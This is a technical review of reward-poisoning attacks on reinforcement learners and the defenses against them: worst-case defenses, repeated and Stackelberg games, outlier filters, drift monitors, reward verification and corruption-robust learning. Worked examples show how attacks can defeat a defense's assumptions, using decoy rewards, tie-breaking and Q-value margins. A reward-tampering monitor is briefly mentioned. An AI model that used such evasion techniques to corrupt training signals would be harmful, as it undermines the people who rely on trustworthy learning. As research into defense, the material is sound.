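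Because the defender knows the attack model, it can compute a table of the scores that the learner would have had in a round for every pair of attacker's margin and assumed margin. It averages these tables over all past rounds, so its estimate of the game becomes more accurate over time. It then predicts that the attacker's next probabilities will be close to the latest ones, and shifts its own probabilities toward the assumed margins that do well against them. This kind of update is called optimistic mirror descent, the "OMD" in the name.

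"UCB" stands for "upper confidence bounds", an allowance for estimation error that the algorithm adds to the average costs. The allowance is used in the proof, but it does not affect which margins the defender favors because it is the same for every assumed margin.

The prediction works well when the attacker's behavior changes slowly, and the regret bound contains a term for how much the attacker's probabilities change from one round to the next.

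| Attacker | Algorithm | Growth of regret | Value at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same margin | OMDUCB-DARP | log T | 9 |
| Learns with Hedge | OMDUCB-DARP | T^(1/4) | 10 |
| Learns with an optimistic method | OMDUCB-DARP | T^(1/3) | 22 |
| Any | Exp3-DARP | √T | 100 |

Hedge is a standard method that gives each option a weight based on its past results. The third row covers a family of methods that, like the defender's, try to predict the opponent's next move. The last column shows how differently the rates grow, but it leaves out constants and, in three rows, logarithmic factors, so the actual regret could be much larger.

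It is hard to see how a defender would get this feedback in practice. The defender might learn the true rewards later, for instance by auditing a sample of outcomes, but an attacker has no reason to reveal its probabilities. The theorem also requires the defender's learning rate to be no higher than the attacker's, and the proof of the two middle rates sets the two learning rates equal. A defender without any of this information has to use Exp3-DARP and accept the √T bound.

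### Whether the defender could ignore the attack

Nika and colleagues prove that even a defender who learns its true score every round can incur regret proportional to T if it ignores the poisoned rewards and the attack model, in which case its average shortfall never shrinks.

The simplest option is to have no defense, in which case the learner plays the target policy in every attacked round. If that policy is equally bad in all of them, the learner loses the same amount each time.

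A more careful learner could ignore the rewards it is shown and rely on the true rewards from past rounds. Suppose there are two actions, and a coin toss in each round decides which one is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Without an attack, the rewards shown reveal the better action. The benchmark uses them and earns 1 per round, while the learner that uses only past rewards earns ½ on average, so its regret over T rounds is T/2. Poisoned rewards can also contain information about the current round that past rewards don't.

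The remaining shortcut is to use both the poisoned rewards and the history, without knowing how the attacker turns one reward function into another. In the example for this case, the true rewards of three actions are either (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with equal probability. The attacker switches between two attack models so that the poisoned rewards are always (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A defender who knows which model is in use can work out the true rewards and earn 0.7 every round, but one who doesn't know can do no better than always play the first action, which averages 0.6.

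The regret is then 0.1 per round. Nika and colleagues give 0.55, but that is the average score of a learner that picks at random between the first and third actions. The conclusion still holds with the corrected figure, since the regret still grows in proportion to T.

These results are weaker evidence about defenses that ignore the attack model than they may seem. In every round, the benchmark has access to the attack model in use, which few real defenders would know. A learner could have linear regret against this benchmark and still score well. In the last example, the learner earns 0.6 when the target action averages 0.4.

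### The experiments

Nika and colleagues tested both algorithms on three small problems, using the Euclidean attack and 20 possible margins for each side, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The attacker aimed to bring the learner's policy close to the target and was penalized for changing the rewards, but the size of the change had a weight of only 0.01, so larger margins added little to the penalty.

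The main test used the Navigation problem, which has 9 states and 2 actions. A difficult sequence of true rewards was constructed by taking the best policy under the original rewards and computing, for each of its neighbors, the nearest reward function that made that neighbor the best policy. The test ran for 10,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 5 runs.

| Learner | What it does | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
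|---|---|---|
| Exp3-DARP | Learns which of 20 assumed margins to use | Levels off early |
| Fixed defense | Always assumes a margin of 0.5 | Grows in proportion to the rounds |
| No defense | Plays the target policy | Grows in proportion to the rounds |
| Naive Exp3 | Ignores the poisoned rewards and learns which of 512 policies to use | Begins to level off very late |

The naive learner has trouble because it must try all 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies (2 actions in each of 9 states) often enough to compare them. Exp3-DARP has only 20 options to compare.

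In the test with random rewards, Nika and colleagues drew each round's rewards from a uniform distribution and used OMDUCB-DARP. The algorithm settled on a good strategy in fewer than 100 rounds, while regret kept growing under the fixed defense and with no defense. They attribute this speed to the full feedback and the short list of margins.

The appendix reports the same tests on the seven-action problem and the 18-state grid world. Exp3-DARP's regret again grew more slowly than the number of rounds, but the other two learners' regret did not. With random rewards, OMDUCB-DARP needed only about 30 rounds in the grid world.

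Neither test included the naive learner. In the grid world, it would have had to choose among nearly 69 billion policies. Nika and colleagues left it out of the seven-action problem because such a small problem would have favored it. Navigation is therefore the only direct comparison. The advantage of modeling the attack is probably smaller when there are fewer policies. In all three problems, the defender also had the right attack model, so the results don't show how well the algorithms perform with a wrong one.

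### Does it hurt to assume too large a margin?

By Theorem 5.2, a defender who overestimates the margin after a real attack loses nothing. But Nika and colleagues report that overestimating it was harmful in Navigation, and that the best assumed margin in the grid world equaled the attacker's. Their paper and the one containing Theorem 5.2 share two authors and study nearly the same defense.

The 2021 preprint that Nika and colleagues build on gives two versions of the problem, one for a known margin and one for an upper bound on the margin. Nika and colleagues use the known-margin version, with the defender's guess as the margin. Their defense therefore considers only true rewards from which an attacker with a margin of exactly θ would have produced the poisoned reward.

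If θ is too large, the set of consistent rewards is empty, and the worst case over it is undefined. For example, an attacker with a margin of 2 would have put B ahead by at least 2, so it can't have produced 7, 8 and 7. A defender who treats 2 as an upper bound on the margin does not have this problem. Theorem 5.2 is about that defender, so the experiments do not contradict it.

This explains why the theorem does not apply, but it does not explain every result. In the seven-action problem, Nika and colleagues found that any assumed margin at or above the attacker's worked about equally well, as if the assumed margin only had to be an upper bound on the attacker's. They do not say what their program does when θ is larger than the observed gap.

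The program may treat every neighbor that trails by up to θ as tied, which would fit all three problems. In the seven-action problem, the best unaltered action trails the target by more than 1.3, so no θ on the list would add a false tie. In the other two, score differences between policies are smaller, so a large θ could add several false ties, each restricting the defender further. This is a guess, but it suggests that the harm comes from how the tie set is built rather than from caution itself.

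A defender can avoid the problem by capping the assumed margin at the observed gap, as Banihashem and colleagues do. The cap also simplifies the repeated game, because the 20 assumed margins then lead to at most two policies in any one round, the defense policy and the target policy. A defender who always assumes 0.95, the largest of these margins, gets the full-knowledge policy whenever the attacker has changed the rewards. The defender still has to learn whether defending is worthwhile, given how often the rewards are genuine and how severe the attacks are.

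### When the defender has to move first

In the repeated game, both sides choose at the same time. But a defender's method may be public, or an attacker may be able to work it out by watching. The game is then a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and picks its best response.

In the three-action example, suppose the defender commits to an assumed margin of 6. An attacker who will accept a total change of at most 10 can achieve a margin of only about 5.7, which is too small to make the defender always play B. If the attacker will accept a change of 11, the attack succeeds against the same commitment. To choose the assumed margin well, the defender therefore needs to know the largest change the attacker will accept, which is a different unknown from the margin and may be no easier to estimate.

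McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, study the Stackelberg problem for a broader range of attacks. (This is not the McMahan who worked on the robot and the hidden sensors.) Their attacker interferes while the learner is acting. At each step, it can move the learner to another state, change what the learner observes, replace its action, or change its reward. The attacker can make only permitted changes, for example only those that look plausible.

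For a fixed policy, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own, in which the "actions" are manipulations. It can solve this efficiently if there are finitely many possible rewards. The defender then solves

maximize over π the minimum of V(π, ν) over every ν in BR(π),

where V is the learner's expected total reward and BR(π) is the set of attacks that are best for the attacker against π. If several are equally good for the attacker, the defender plans for the one that hurts most.

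This problem is NP-hard even to approximate. The difficulty comes from attacks on observations, because a learner that can't trust its observations doesn't know which state it is in. Planning with incomplete information about the state is known to be hard, and McMahan and colleagues show that the defense problem includes it as a special case. They take any such planning problem in which each state produces a fixed observation, and limit the attacker to showing the learner that observation in place of the state. The best defense is then the solution to the original planning problem.

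If the learner sees the state and the attacker does not tamper with its observations, the defender can efficiently find an optimal policy when the attacker only wants to minimize the learner's reward or when the task has a fixed number of steps. In the second case, the defender works backward from the last step. At each step, it tries every action, computes the attacker's best reply and keeps the action with the best result.

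The resulting policy is deterministic, since randomizing gains the learner nothing when the attacker sees each action before replying. The defense policy for poisoned rewards does randomize, because the attacker in that setting has to alter the rewards before the learner acts, and mixing actions can cancel out an unknown change.

McMahan and colleagues give an example on a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where an attacker could strike only in two unmonitored corners. The best ordinary policy earned 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified the agent's observations, 0 when it moved the agent, and −160 when it replaced the agent's actions. The defense policy took the agent between the two corners and still earned 3.

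Some researchers object to defenses built for one known attack, citing the work of Banihashem and colleagues as an example. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume the victim knows the attacker's algorithm, and that an attacker could lie about its method to lure the defender into a bad policy. The objection applies to the assumed margin, since an attacker who convinces the defender that margins are small can then use a larger one. Their further claim that the defense can't be computed efficiently is wrong for Euclidean attacks, where a linear program is enough.

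Their defense does not solve the problem of poisoned training rewards. The learner no longer needs to know the attack algorithm, but it must know what the attacker can do and, unless the attacker is purely hostile, what it wants. More importantly, their game scores the learner by the reward it receives after tampering, so an attacker who inflates the reward for a bad action would raise the learner's score. Nika and colleagues suggest a Stackelberg version of their own game, which scores the learner by the true reward, as future work.

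## How the defense performs in simulation and when its assumptions fail

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defense on three small simulated problems. In each, the simulated attacker behaves exactly as the defender assumes. The 2021 preprint and the 2023 version report the same true scores:

| Problem | States | Actions | Best policy | Target policy (no defense) | Defense policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
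| Chain | 4 | 2 | 0.34 | −0.42 | 0.03 |
| Navigation | 9 | 2 | 0.45 | −0.26 | Varies with the margins |
| Grid world | 18 | 4 | −0.70 | −1.75 | Varies with the margins |

In the chain, the defense recovered about 59% of the score the learner lost to the attack. Under the poisoned reward, the policy that is best under the true reward scores lowest of the three policies, at −0.03. In both versions of the paper, the caption of the chain figure swaps the target policy's true score and its poisoned score of 0.11. The table beside it is right, since the target policy spends most of its time in the last state, where the true reward is −0.5.

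Navigation is a network of nine states in which each action moves the learner along an arrow 90% of the time and to a random state otherwise. The true reward is −2.5 in the starting state and three others, 1 in two states, and 0 in the remaining three.

In the grid world, the learner has to get from a start cell to a goal cell around some walls. It receives a reward of −1 for trying to enter an ordinary cell, −10 for a gray cell, and +2 for the goal. Even the best policy has a negative score, because one action in ten fails and can move the learner out of the goal, after which it receives negative rewards on its way back.

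### Real and assumed margins

Banihashem and colleagues varied both the attacker's margin and the assumed margin between 0.1 and 0.9 in Navigation and the grid world. The defense did much better than the target policy whenever the assumed margin was at least as large as the attacker's.

Most of this pattern follows from the theorems on the assumed margin. For each real margin, the theorems leave only one defended score undetermined, and the simulations are useful mainly for showing how high that score is.

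Banihashem and colleagues show these scores only as colors. The highest label on the color scale is 0.30 for Navigation and −0.8 for the grid world. If the scale covers just the range of the scores, as it usually does by default in plotting software, the defense with the most favorable margins recovers at least 79% of the loss in Navigation and 90% in the grid world.

Nika and colleagues repeated the Navigation test with the 20 margins per side from their repeated game. They again got scores of −0.26 for the target policy and 0.45 for the best policy, and describe the defended policy as near-optimal "in almost all scenarios". That description is hard to reconcile with the theory, because the defender underestimates the margin in nearly half of the 400 combinations and should then end up with the target policy.

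Their test is also not an independent replication, since two of the three authors worked on the original defense. No outside group appears to have published a replication, although the code is available with the 2023 version.

All three problems come from papers on attacks. Rakhsha and colleagues designed the chain and Navigation problems and varied the first state's reward from −5 to 5 to see how the cost of an attack changed. The defense tests use only −2.5. They show that the method works as intended on a few problems, but give little evidence of how much it would typically recover on others.

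### Random noise in the rewards

Banihashem and colleagues also added random noise (standard deviation σ up to 0.5) to every reward. In one test they added it before the attack, so the attacker started from slightly wrong rewards. In the other they added it afterward, so the defender saw a noisy version of the poisoned rewards. The attacker's margin was 0.1, the defender set no upper limit on it, and each data point was an average of 100 runs.

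The defense policy scored higher on average than the target policy in both tests, but noise after the attack did more damage. The three-action example shows why. Actions A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 3 and 9, and B is the target. Suppose the noise adds 0.2 to A's reward, subtracts 0.05 from B's and adds 0.15 to C's. The tolerance is the largest difference between two leads that still count as tied.

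| Noise | Rewards the defender sees | Tolerance | Policy | Certificate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 7.1, 8.1, 7.1 | 0.0001 | Equal thirds | 7.43 | 7.33 |
| After the attack | 7.2, 7.95, 7.15 | 0.0001 | A and B equally | 7.58 | 6.50 |
| After the attack | 7.2, 7.95, 7.15 | 0.1 | Equal thirds | 7.43 | 7.33 |

An attacker who starts from noisy rewards still solves the attack problem exactly, so A and C trail B by the same amount as before. The certificate holds for the noisy rewards, and it can be wrong about the true score by at most a weighted average of the noise, which is 0.1 here.

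Noise after the attack breaks the tie. B now leads A by 0.75 and C by 0.80, so the defender concludes that only A's reward could have been lowered. It stops guarding against the attacker having moved reward from C to B, and loses 0.83. Much smaller noise would have the same effect, because with a tolerance of 0.0001 the two leads have to match almost perfectly. At a σ of 0.1, they would match less than once in a thousand attempts.

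Banihashem and colleagues therefore also tried a tolerance of 0.1, which helped when there was noise. In the three-action example, this tolerance recovers the tie 52% of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 11% when σ is 0.5.

A wider tolerance can also lower the score when there is no noise, because it adds false ties. In the chain, the neighbor that turns back in the last state scores 0.14 below the target. That gap is close enough to the margin of 0.1 to count as a tie under the wider tolerance. The false tie adds a constraint, which lowers the defense policy's true score from 0.03 to 0.002.

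Missing a tie is more serious than detecting a false one, because it removes a constraint that the certificate depends on. A false tie makes the defender more cautious than necessary, but the certificate still holds. A defender who cares most about the guarantee should therefore prefer a tolerance that is too wide to one that is too narrow. Banihashem and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing the tolerance to future work.

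Comparing the defense with the target policy may overstate the defense's benefit when the noise is heavy. An undefended learner picks the policy that looks best, and noise added after the attack can change which policy that is. At a σ of 0.5 in the chain, the tied neighbor would look better than the target about 39% of the time. The neighbor's true score is 0.14, so in those cases the noise would partly undo the attack without any defense.

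### Attacks that change more than they need to

An attacker who knows about the defense can break the ties on purpose, unlike random noise. Banihashem and colleagues did not simulate such an attack, but the three-action example is small enough to work out by hand.

Suppose the attacker lowers A to 6.8 instead of 7, so the defender sees 6.8, 8 and 7. Only C now trails B by exactly 1, and the defender plays B and C equally often. Its certificate is 7.5, but it earns (3 + 9)/2 = 6, so the certificate is false. This attack changes the rewards by a distance of 6.26, only 1.6% more than the smallest attack's 6.16.

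The learner still does better than the 3 it would earn without a defense. To make the defense worse than useless, the attacker needs a decoy. Add a fourth action, D, with a true reward of 0. A cost-minimal attacker would ignore D, since it is already far behind B. This attacker raises it to 7 and lowers A and C to 6.9:

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Probability under the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
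| A | 10 | 6.9 | 0 |
| B (target) | 3 | 8 | ½ |
| C | 9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| D (decoy) | 0 | 7 | ½ |

D is the only action in the tie set, so the defender plays B and D equally often. It expects 7.5 but earns 1.5, half of what it would have earned by trusting the poisoned rewards. The attack has a distance of about 9.4, roughly 1.5 times that of the smallest attack. If D's true reward were −1,000, the defender would earn about −500 under the same kind of attack, although the attacker would have to change D's reward by 1,007.

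The simple rule of never playing the target's action does even worse here. D appears to have the highest reward among the other actions, so the learner plays it every time and earns 0. The rule is safe against a cost-minimal attacker only because such an attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action, and this attacker does.

A wider tolerance is a partial remedy. If it is wide enough to count A, C and D as tied, the learner plays all four actions equally often and earns 5.5. The certificate of 7.2 is still false, because no tolerance can make up for a raised decoy.

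Reasoning backward from the attacker's goal leaves the defender vulnerable to an attacker who is willing to change the rewards slightly more than necessary. The defender treats the target policy's small lead over another action as evidence that the attacker lowered that action's reward, and such an attacker can fake that evidence.

### Attacks that earlier papers proposed

An attacker can break the defense's assumptions without trying to fool the defender. Ma and colleagues' attack, for example, puts the margin on Q-values instead of scores, which hides most of the ties.

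Suppose actions do not affect transitions and the learner spends 90% of its time in one state and 10% in another. In each state, the target's action is worth 0 and the alternative is worth 10. With one record per action and a Q-value margin of 1, the smallest Euclidean attack raises the target's action to 5.5 and lowers the alternative to 4.5 in both states.

A lead in score is the lead in Q-value times the share of time spent in the state, so the target leads one neighbor by 0.9 and the other by 0.1. The defender takes the smaller lead as the margin and therefore finds a tie only in the rarely visited state. It plays both actions equally often there, but always plays the target action in the frequently visited state. It expects to earn 5.45 but earns 0.5. It would have earned 5 if it had recognized both ties.

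A defender who knew that the attacker used Q-values could rewrite the constraints to match. But a defender who saw only the rewards could not detect the mistake, because those rewards are also consistent with a Euclidean attack with a score margin of 0.1.

Attacks on a learner that is still gathering experience also depart from the model because every altered reward adds to the total change the attacker tries to keep small. The Euclidean attack on the three-action example would have to add 5 every time the learner played B, even long after the learner had settled on B. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and alter only those for other actions, which the learner tries less and less often.

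In the example, the poisoned rewards are then 2, 3 and 2. Both ties are intact, so the Euclidean defender plays all three actions equally often. It expects 2⅓ but earns 7⅓. The certificate holds because this attack only lowers rewards, so every policy earns at least as much as it would under the poisoned rewards.

The defender would do worse with the right model of this attacker. The target policy would then be safe too, and since it has the highest apparent score, it would have the best worst case. The defender would therefore play B and earn 3. The good result here depends on a mistaken belief about the attacker, so it is weak evidence that the defense is robust to such mistakes.

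Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also leave the target's rewards unchanged, but their attacker maximizes the margin instead of minimizing the change. Their program does not penalize raising the reward of a poor action as long as the target keeps its lead, so it could produce something like the decoy by accident.

Some attackers can also tamper with transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues found that, in the chain and in Navigation, attacking rewards and transitions together could require much smaller changes than attacking rewards alone. The defender computes every occupancy measure from the transition rule, so if that rule is wrong, the defender's scores, ties and certificate can be wrong too.

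### Problems the defender cannot list in full

Even when the attacker has not altered the transitions, the defender in these simulations knows more than most learners do, because it has the exact transition rule and a complete table of rewards. A learner that works from recorded data has only estimates of both.

This would not necessarily destroy the ties in the setting Ma and colleagues study, where the attacker knows the data and exactly how the learner turns them into estimates. If such an attacker used a score margin, the ties would be exact in the learner's estimated model, and the defender could find them there. The certificate would then apply to the estimated model, and the learner's real score could be lower if the transition estimates were poor.

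If the attacker did not have the learner's estimates, the attack would create only approximate ties, and the defender would have the same problem that noise after the attack causes.

The defense faces a more basic difficulty in large problems with continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot. Changing the target policy's action at a single point usually has no effect on the score, so the tie set has no clear meaning. Banihashem and colleagues expect their general approach of planning for the worst consistent reward to remain useful in such problems, but have not worked out a version for them.

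Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their attacks on learned approximations of three continuous control tasks, with targets such as making a simulated robot run backward. Among the approximations that their theory classed as vulnerable, the learner adopted the attacker's behavior in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. They cite the defense as related work but did not test it. The defense's own largest test of how much reward it recovers used an environment with 18 states.

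## Finding altered rewards compared with planning around them

A detector identifies altered rewards, then removes or corrects them. If it works, the learner can train normally and may find the best policy under the true rewards. The worst-case defense doesn't try to identify which rewards were altered, and its policy usually falls short of the best one.

Removing altered rewards is enough only if unaltered ones remain. A learner with thousands of recorded rewards loses little by dropping a few. In the three-action example, the attacker changed true rewards of 10, 3 and 9 to 7, 8 and 7, so even with a perfect detector, removing the altered rewards would leave the learner with none. Correcting the rewards instead would require information from another source.

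### Filtering out unusual rewards

An outlier filter discards rewards that lie far from the rest. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) uses one to protect an agent that controls a wireless network. The attacker waits until the agent is doing well, then shrinks its reward or reverses the sign. The filter first collects ten clean rewards and computes their mean and standard deviation. It then clips each new reward to between −2 and 2, and discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean of recently accepted rewards.

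Under the sign-reversing attack, the agent achieved a higher data rate with the filter than without it, averaged over ten training runs. A stricter cutoff of one standard deviation also worked. Tashman and Cherkaoui show these results as learning curves and do not report how many altered rewards the filter caught or how many genuine ones it discarded. If genuine rewards followed a bell curve, the stricter cutoff would discard about a third of them.

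Unlike the worst-case defense, the filter needs a clean period at the start, but it needs no model of what the attacker wants. It also relies on the altered rewards looking unusual, and a cost-minimal attack can make them look more ordinary than the genuine ones. If the learner tries the three actions equally often during the clean period, the rewards have a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 3.1. All three poisoned rewards are within one standard deviation of the mean, while B's true reward of 3 is not, so the stricter filter would accept the whole attack and discard genuine rewards for B.

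Researchers knew about this weakness from supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang studied it in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Banihashem and colleagues cite both papers when they say that such defenses stop some attacks but remain vulnerable in general. An attacker who knows roughly what a filter accepts can choose changes that pass it.

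A more recent test on human preference data also gave poor results. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) covers attacks on an image generator's reward model, which is trained on pairs of images with one marked as better. Two detectors based on reward scores ranked a poisoned pair as more suspicious than a clean one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of poisoned ones. If 50 of 1,000 pairs were poisoned, such a detector would discard about 48 clean pairs and catch at most four poisoned ones.

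### Watching for changes during training

A monitor checks for changes in the rewards over time, or in how well they fit what the learner has already learned. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes one that summarizes the rewards in ten numbers, including their mean, variance, trend and count of sudden jumps. An isolation forest algorithm then scores how unusual the combination of numbers is. The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of scores on the training data, so about a tenth of ordinary stretches of rewards would trigger an alarm. The monitor is mainly meant to catch learners that exploit or tamper with their own rewards, rather than an outside attacker.

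The framework also uses cryptographic checksums, which can detect a changed reward even if it looks ordinary. They can't detect a change the attacker made before the system computed the checksum.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, monitor values instead. Their learner has estimated the Q-value of every state-action pair before the attack. At each later step, it computes

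Q(s, a) − r − γ · V(s′),

where r is the reward it receives and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state under the best policy. With exact estimates and no attack, this difference averages zero for each pair. The learner averages it separately for each pair, ignores pairs with too few visits, and declares an attack if the largest average exceeds (1 + γ) · ε̄ in size. Here ε̄ is an upper bound on the error in its Q-values.

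Rani and Franceschetti designed the test for an attacker who falsifies the states the learner sees. They prove that, given enough data, it detects the attack without false alarms only if the falsified states shift every pair's average by more than 2(1 + γ) · ε̄. An attacker with a perfect model of the transitions causes no shift, so the test does not detect the attack.

Altered rewards are easier to catch this way, because adding δ to the reward for a state-action pair moves that pair's average reward by exactly δ, however much the attacker knows. With γ at 0.9 and ε̄ at 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.19, and any change above 0.38 triggers the alarm once the learner has visited the pair often enough. The changes of 3, 5 and 2 in the three-action example would be easy to detect.

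But the learner needs Q-values from before the attack. If it has only seen 7, 8 and 7, its Q-values fit those rewards perfectly and every average is zero. The worst-case defense is for a learner that receives one finished table of rewards and has no earlier period to compare it with.

### Checking rewards against a trusted source

A defender that can obtain some true rewards can compare them with the ones it received. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) propose training in several environments and comparing the variance of the observed rewards with the variance of the expected clean ones. They declare an attack if the ratio is too high. They assume that an attacker can't poison every environment.

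This is an odd use of the information, because a defender who knows the expected clean reward in each environment could subtract it from the observed one. An attack can also lower the variance. If the clean rewards in three environments are 10, 3 and 9 and the attacker lowers the 10 to 7, the variance falls from 14.3 to 9.3 and the defense raises no alarm. Bouhaddi and Adi leave experimental comparisons with other defenses for future work.

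In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) ask how many true rewards a learner needs. They study bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with random rewards, in this case between 0 and 1. The learner acts for T rounds, and its regret is the true reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Good algorithms keep regret on the order of log T.

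A simple attack defeats all of them. The attacker sets the reward to zero whenever the learner takes any action except the target. The learner soon settles on the target action and tries the others less and less, so the attacker has to interfere only about log T times, but the learner's regret grows in proportion to T.

Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay to see the true reward in any round it chooses. Their simplest method verifies every reward until the learner is almost certain which action is best, with an error probability of 1/T. The learner then takes that action for the remaining rounds and ignores the rewards. Its expected regret is back to the order of log T whatever the attacker does, and the expected number of verifications is on the order of

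Σ log T / Δ_i², summed over the actions that are not best,

where Δ_i is how far action i's average reward falls short of the best. With average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and leaving out constants, this comes to about 940 verifications for 10,000 rounds and 1,410 for a million. Nearly all of them go toward telling the best two actions apart. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can restore regret of order log T with substantially fewer than log T verifications.

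Regret can be higher when the number of verifications is fixed and the attacker has no limit. With N verifications and K actions, regret on some problems is at least a constant times T · √(K/N), so halving this bound takes four times as many verifications. In these problems, the actions' rewards are very close together.

A third method corrects rewards instead of discarding them. When an action's observed average is too far from its verified average, the method moves the observed average back to the edge of a permitted range. If the attacker can change the rewards by at most C in total and must commit to each change before seeing the learner's action, this method limits regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√N.

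Verification needs a secure channel or an audit, which the worst-case defense does not require. But verification assumes nothing about the attacker's goal or cost measure, and it is hard to see what could replace it if the attacker can change everything else.

### What the rewards alone can reveal

Suppose the defender has only the numbers 7, 8 and 7. The consistent set always includes the poisoned reward, so no test of the reward function alone can prove that an attack happened. An empty tie set, however, proves that the assumed attacker changed nothing.

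The tie between A and C is evidence of an attack, though not proof. To estimate roughly how strong the evidence is, suppose each genuine reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, recorded to one decimal place. Among cases with a single best action, the other two tie 1.5% of the time, or 0.15% if rewards are recorded to two decimal places. If an attacker instead promotes the worst of three actions by a small margin, the other two tie about half the time.

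If one in ten such reward tables came from this kind of attack, seeing a tie at one decimal place would raise the chance of an attack to about 80%, and seeing no tie would lower it to about 5%. In the example, defending was worthwhile when the chance of an attack was above about 13%, so checking for a tie could determine whether to defend. The worst-case defense ignores probabilities, so it doesn't use this evidence.

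Counting ties would not expose the attack on the four-state chain, because the attack left only one neighbor tied, and genuine rewards usually do too. A defender who knew the margin was exactly 0.1 would have better evidence, because a genuine gap would rarely be exactly 0.1.

Noise added after the attack also weakens the evidence, because the defender must then count near-ties. With a tolerance of 0.1, genuine rewards spread evenly between 0 and 10 produce a near-tie 3% of the time. Heavy noise can still hide a tie the attack created.

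Ties are normal in many environments. If two parts of a maze are mirror images, wrong turns at matching points reduce the total reward by the same amount. Designers also like round numbers, and most moves in the grid world from the simulations have a reward of exactly −1. A defender there would have to work out how many ties the layout produces without an attack before treating any as suspicious.

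A defender who knows the structure of the true rewards can detect an attack that a check for ties would miss. In the chain, the true reward depends only on the state, but the poisoned rewards in the second state are 0.50 for going left and 0.13 for going right. A defender who knew that the two should be equal would know that someone had changed the rewards.

### Using true rewards to shrink the consistent set

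The defender can also use the rule to work out how large the attack on the chain was. Only one neighbor is tied, so the consistent set has a single unknown multiplier. The attack cannot have changed the reward for going left in the second state, because neither the target nor the tied neighbor ever goes left there. The true reward for going right there must therefore also be 0.50. From this the defender can calculate that the multiplier is about 1.2 and recover every true reward. The learner can then play the best policy and earn 0.34 instead of 0.03.

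A verified reward works the same way, because it gives the defender one equation for the unknown multipliers. The table shows what happens in the three-action example if the defender verifies one reward and still assumes a cost-minimal Euclidean attack.

| Verified reward | Possible true rewards (A, B, C) | Best worst-case policy | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 + α_A, 8 − α_A − α_C, 7 + α_C | Equal thirds | 7⅓ |
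| A = 10 | 10, 5 − α_C, 7 + α_C | Always A | 10 |
| B = 3 | 7 + α_A, 3, 12 − α_A | A and C equally | 9.5 |
| C = 9 | 7 + α_A, 6 − α_A, 9 | Always C | 9 |

The multipliers are never negative, and in the third row α_A is at most 5. Any one of these checks would also prove that someone had changed the rewards.

Verification can also keep the defender from giving up reward needlessly when nothing was altered. If B's verified reward were 8, both multipliers would have to be zero. The rewards for A and C would then be genuine too, and the learner could safely play B.

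With more states, verifying the reward of every tied action is enough to recover the whole reward function. A tied action's true reward exceeds its poisoned one by its multiplier times the share of time its neighbor policy spends on it, so each check reveals one multiplier. In the grid world, recovering all 72 rewards would take at most 54 checks, and far fewer if few neighbors are tied. The checks have to be accurate, though, because if a neighbor spends only 1% of its time on the action, an error of 0.1 in the verified reward becomes an error of 10 in the multiplier.

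Neither Banihashem and colleagues nor Rangi and colleagues combine the two methods. For future work, Banihashem and colleagues suggest using prior knowledge to rule out implausible true rewards, and Rangi and colleagues suggest extending verification from bandits to reinforcement learning.

Verifying rewards could also show the defender that its model of the attacker is wrong. In the earlier decoy attack, one check of action D would reveal a true reward of 0, below its poisoned reward of 7. No reward function in the consistent set gives D a reward of 0, so the defender would know not to trust the certificate.

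## Learning algorithms that tolerate a limited amount of corruption

Verification needs a trusted source of true rewards. Corruption-robust learning needs no such source, but assumes that the attacker can alter only a limited amount of data. Within that limit, the attacker can make any change for any purpose, however inefficient. If C is the total amount of corruption, the typical guarantee is

regret ≤ (regret without corruption) + (a constant) × C.

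With a corruption-tolerant algorithm, a small amount of corruption should reduce the learner's true reward only slightly. Standard algorithms have no such guarantee, because they rely on early data to decide which actions are worth trying again. An attacker who corrupts only the first few episodes can keep them choosing worse actions for a long time.

### Counting corrupted episodes

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, were the first to study this problem for tasks with several steps, where an attacker can corrupt both rewards and transitions. Their learner acts for many episodes of H steps each and doesn't know C, the number of corrupted episodes. Before each episode, the attacker sees the learner's action probabilities, but not the actions it will draw, and can then replace the whole decision process for that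 episode.

Some loss is unavoidable. In each corrupted episode, the attacker can set the reward to zero for every action except the one the learner is least likely to take. The learner then misses most of the available reward at every step, so its regret is on the order of C · H.

The algorithm runs several learners in parallel, numbered from 1. Learner ℓ receives each episode's data with probability roughly 1/2^ℓ. If 1,000 episodes are corrupted, learner 10 will receive about one of them on average. Learner 10 learns slowly because it has little data, but it can rule out bad actions for the faster learners, whose estimates corruption may have distorted.

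The resulting regret over T steps is on the order of C · √T, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. If some actions are clearly better than others, log T can replace √T. The factor of C is a serious weakness. With a million steps and C = 1,000 corrupted episodes, C · √T is already a million, which is as much as the learner could lose by earning no reward.

### Giving uncertain data less weight

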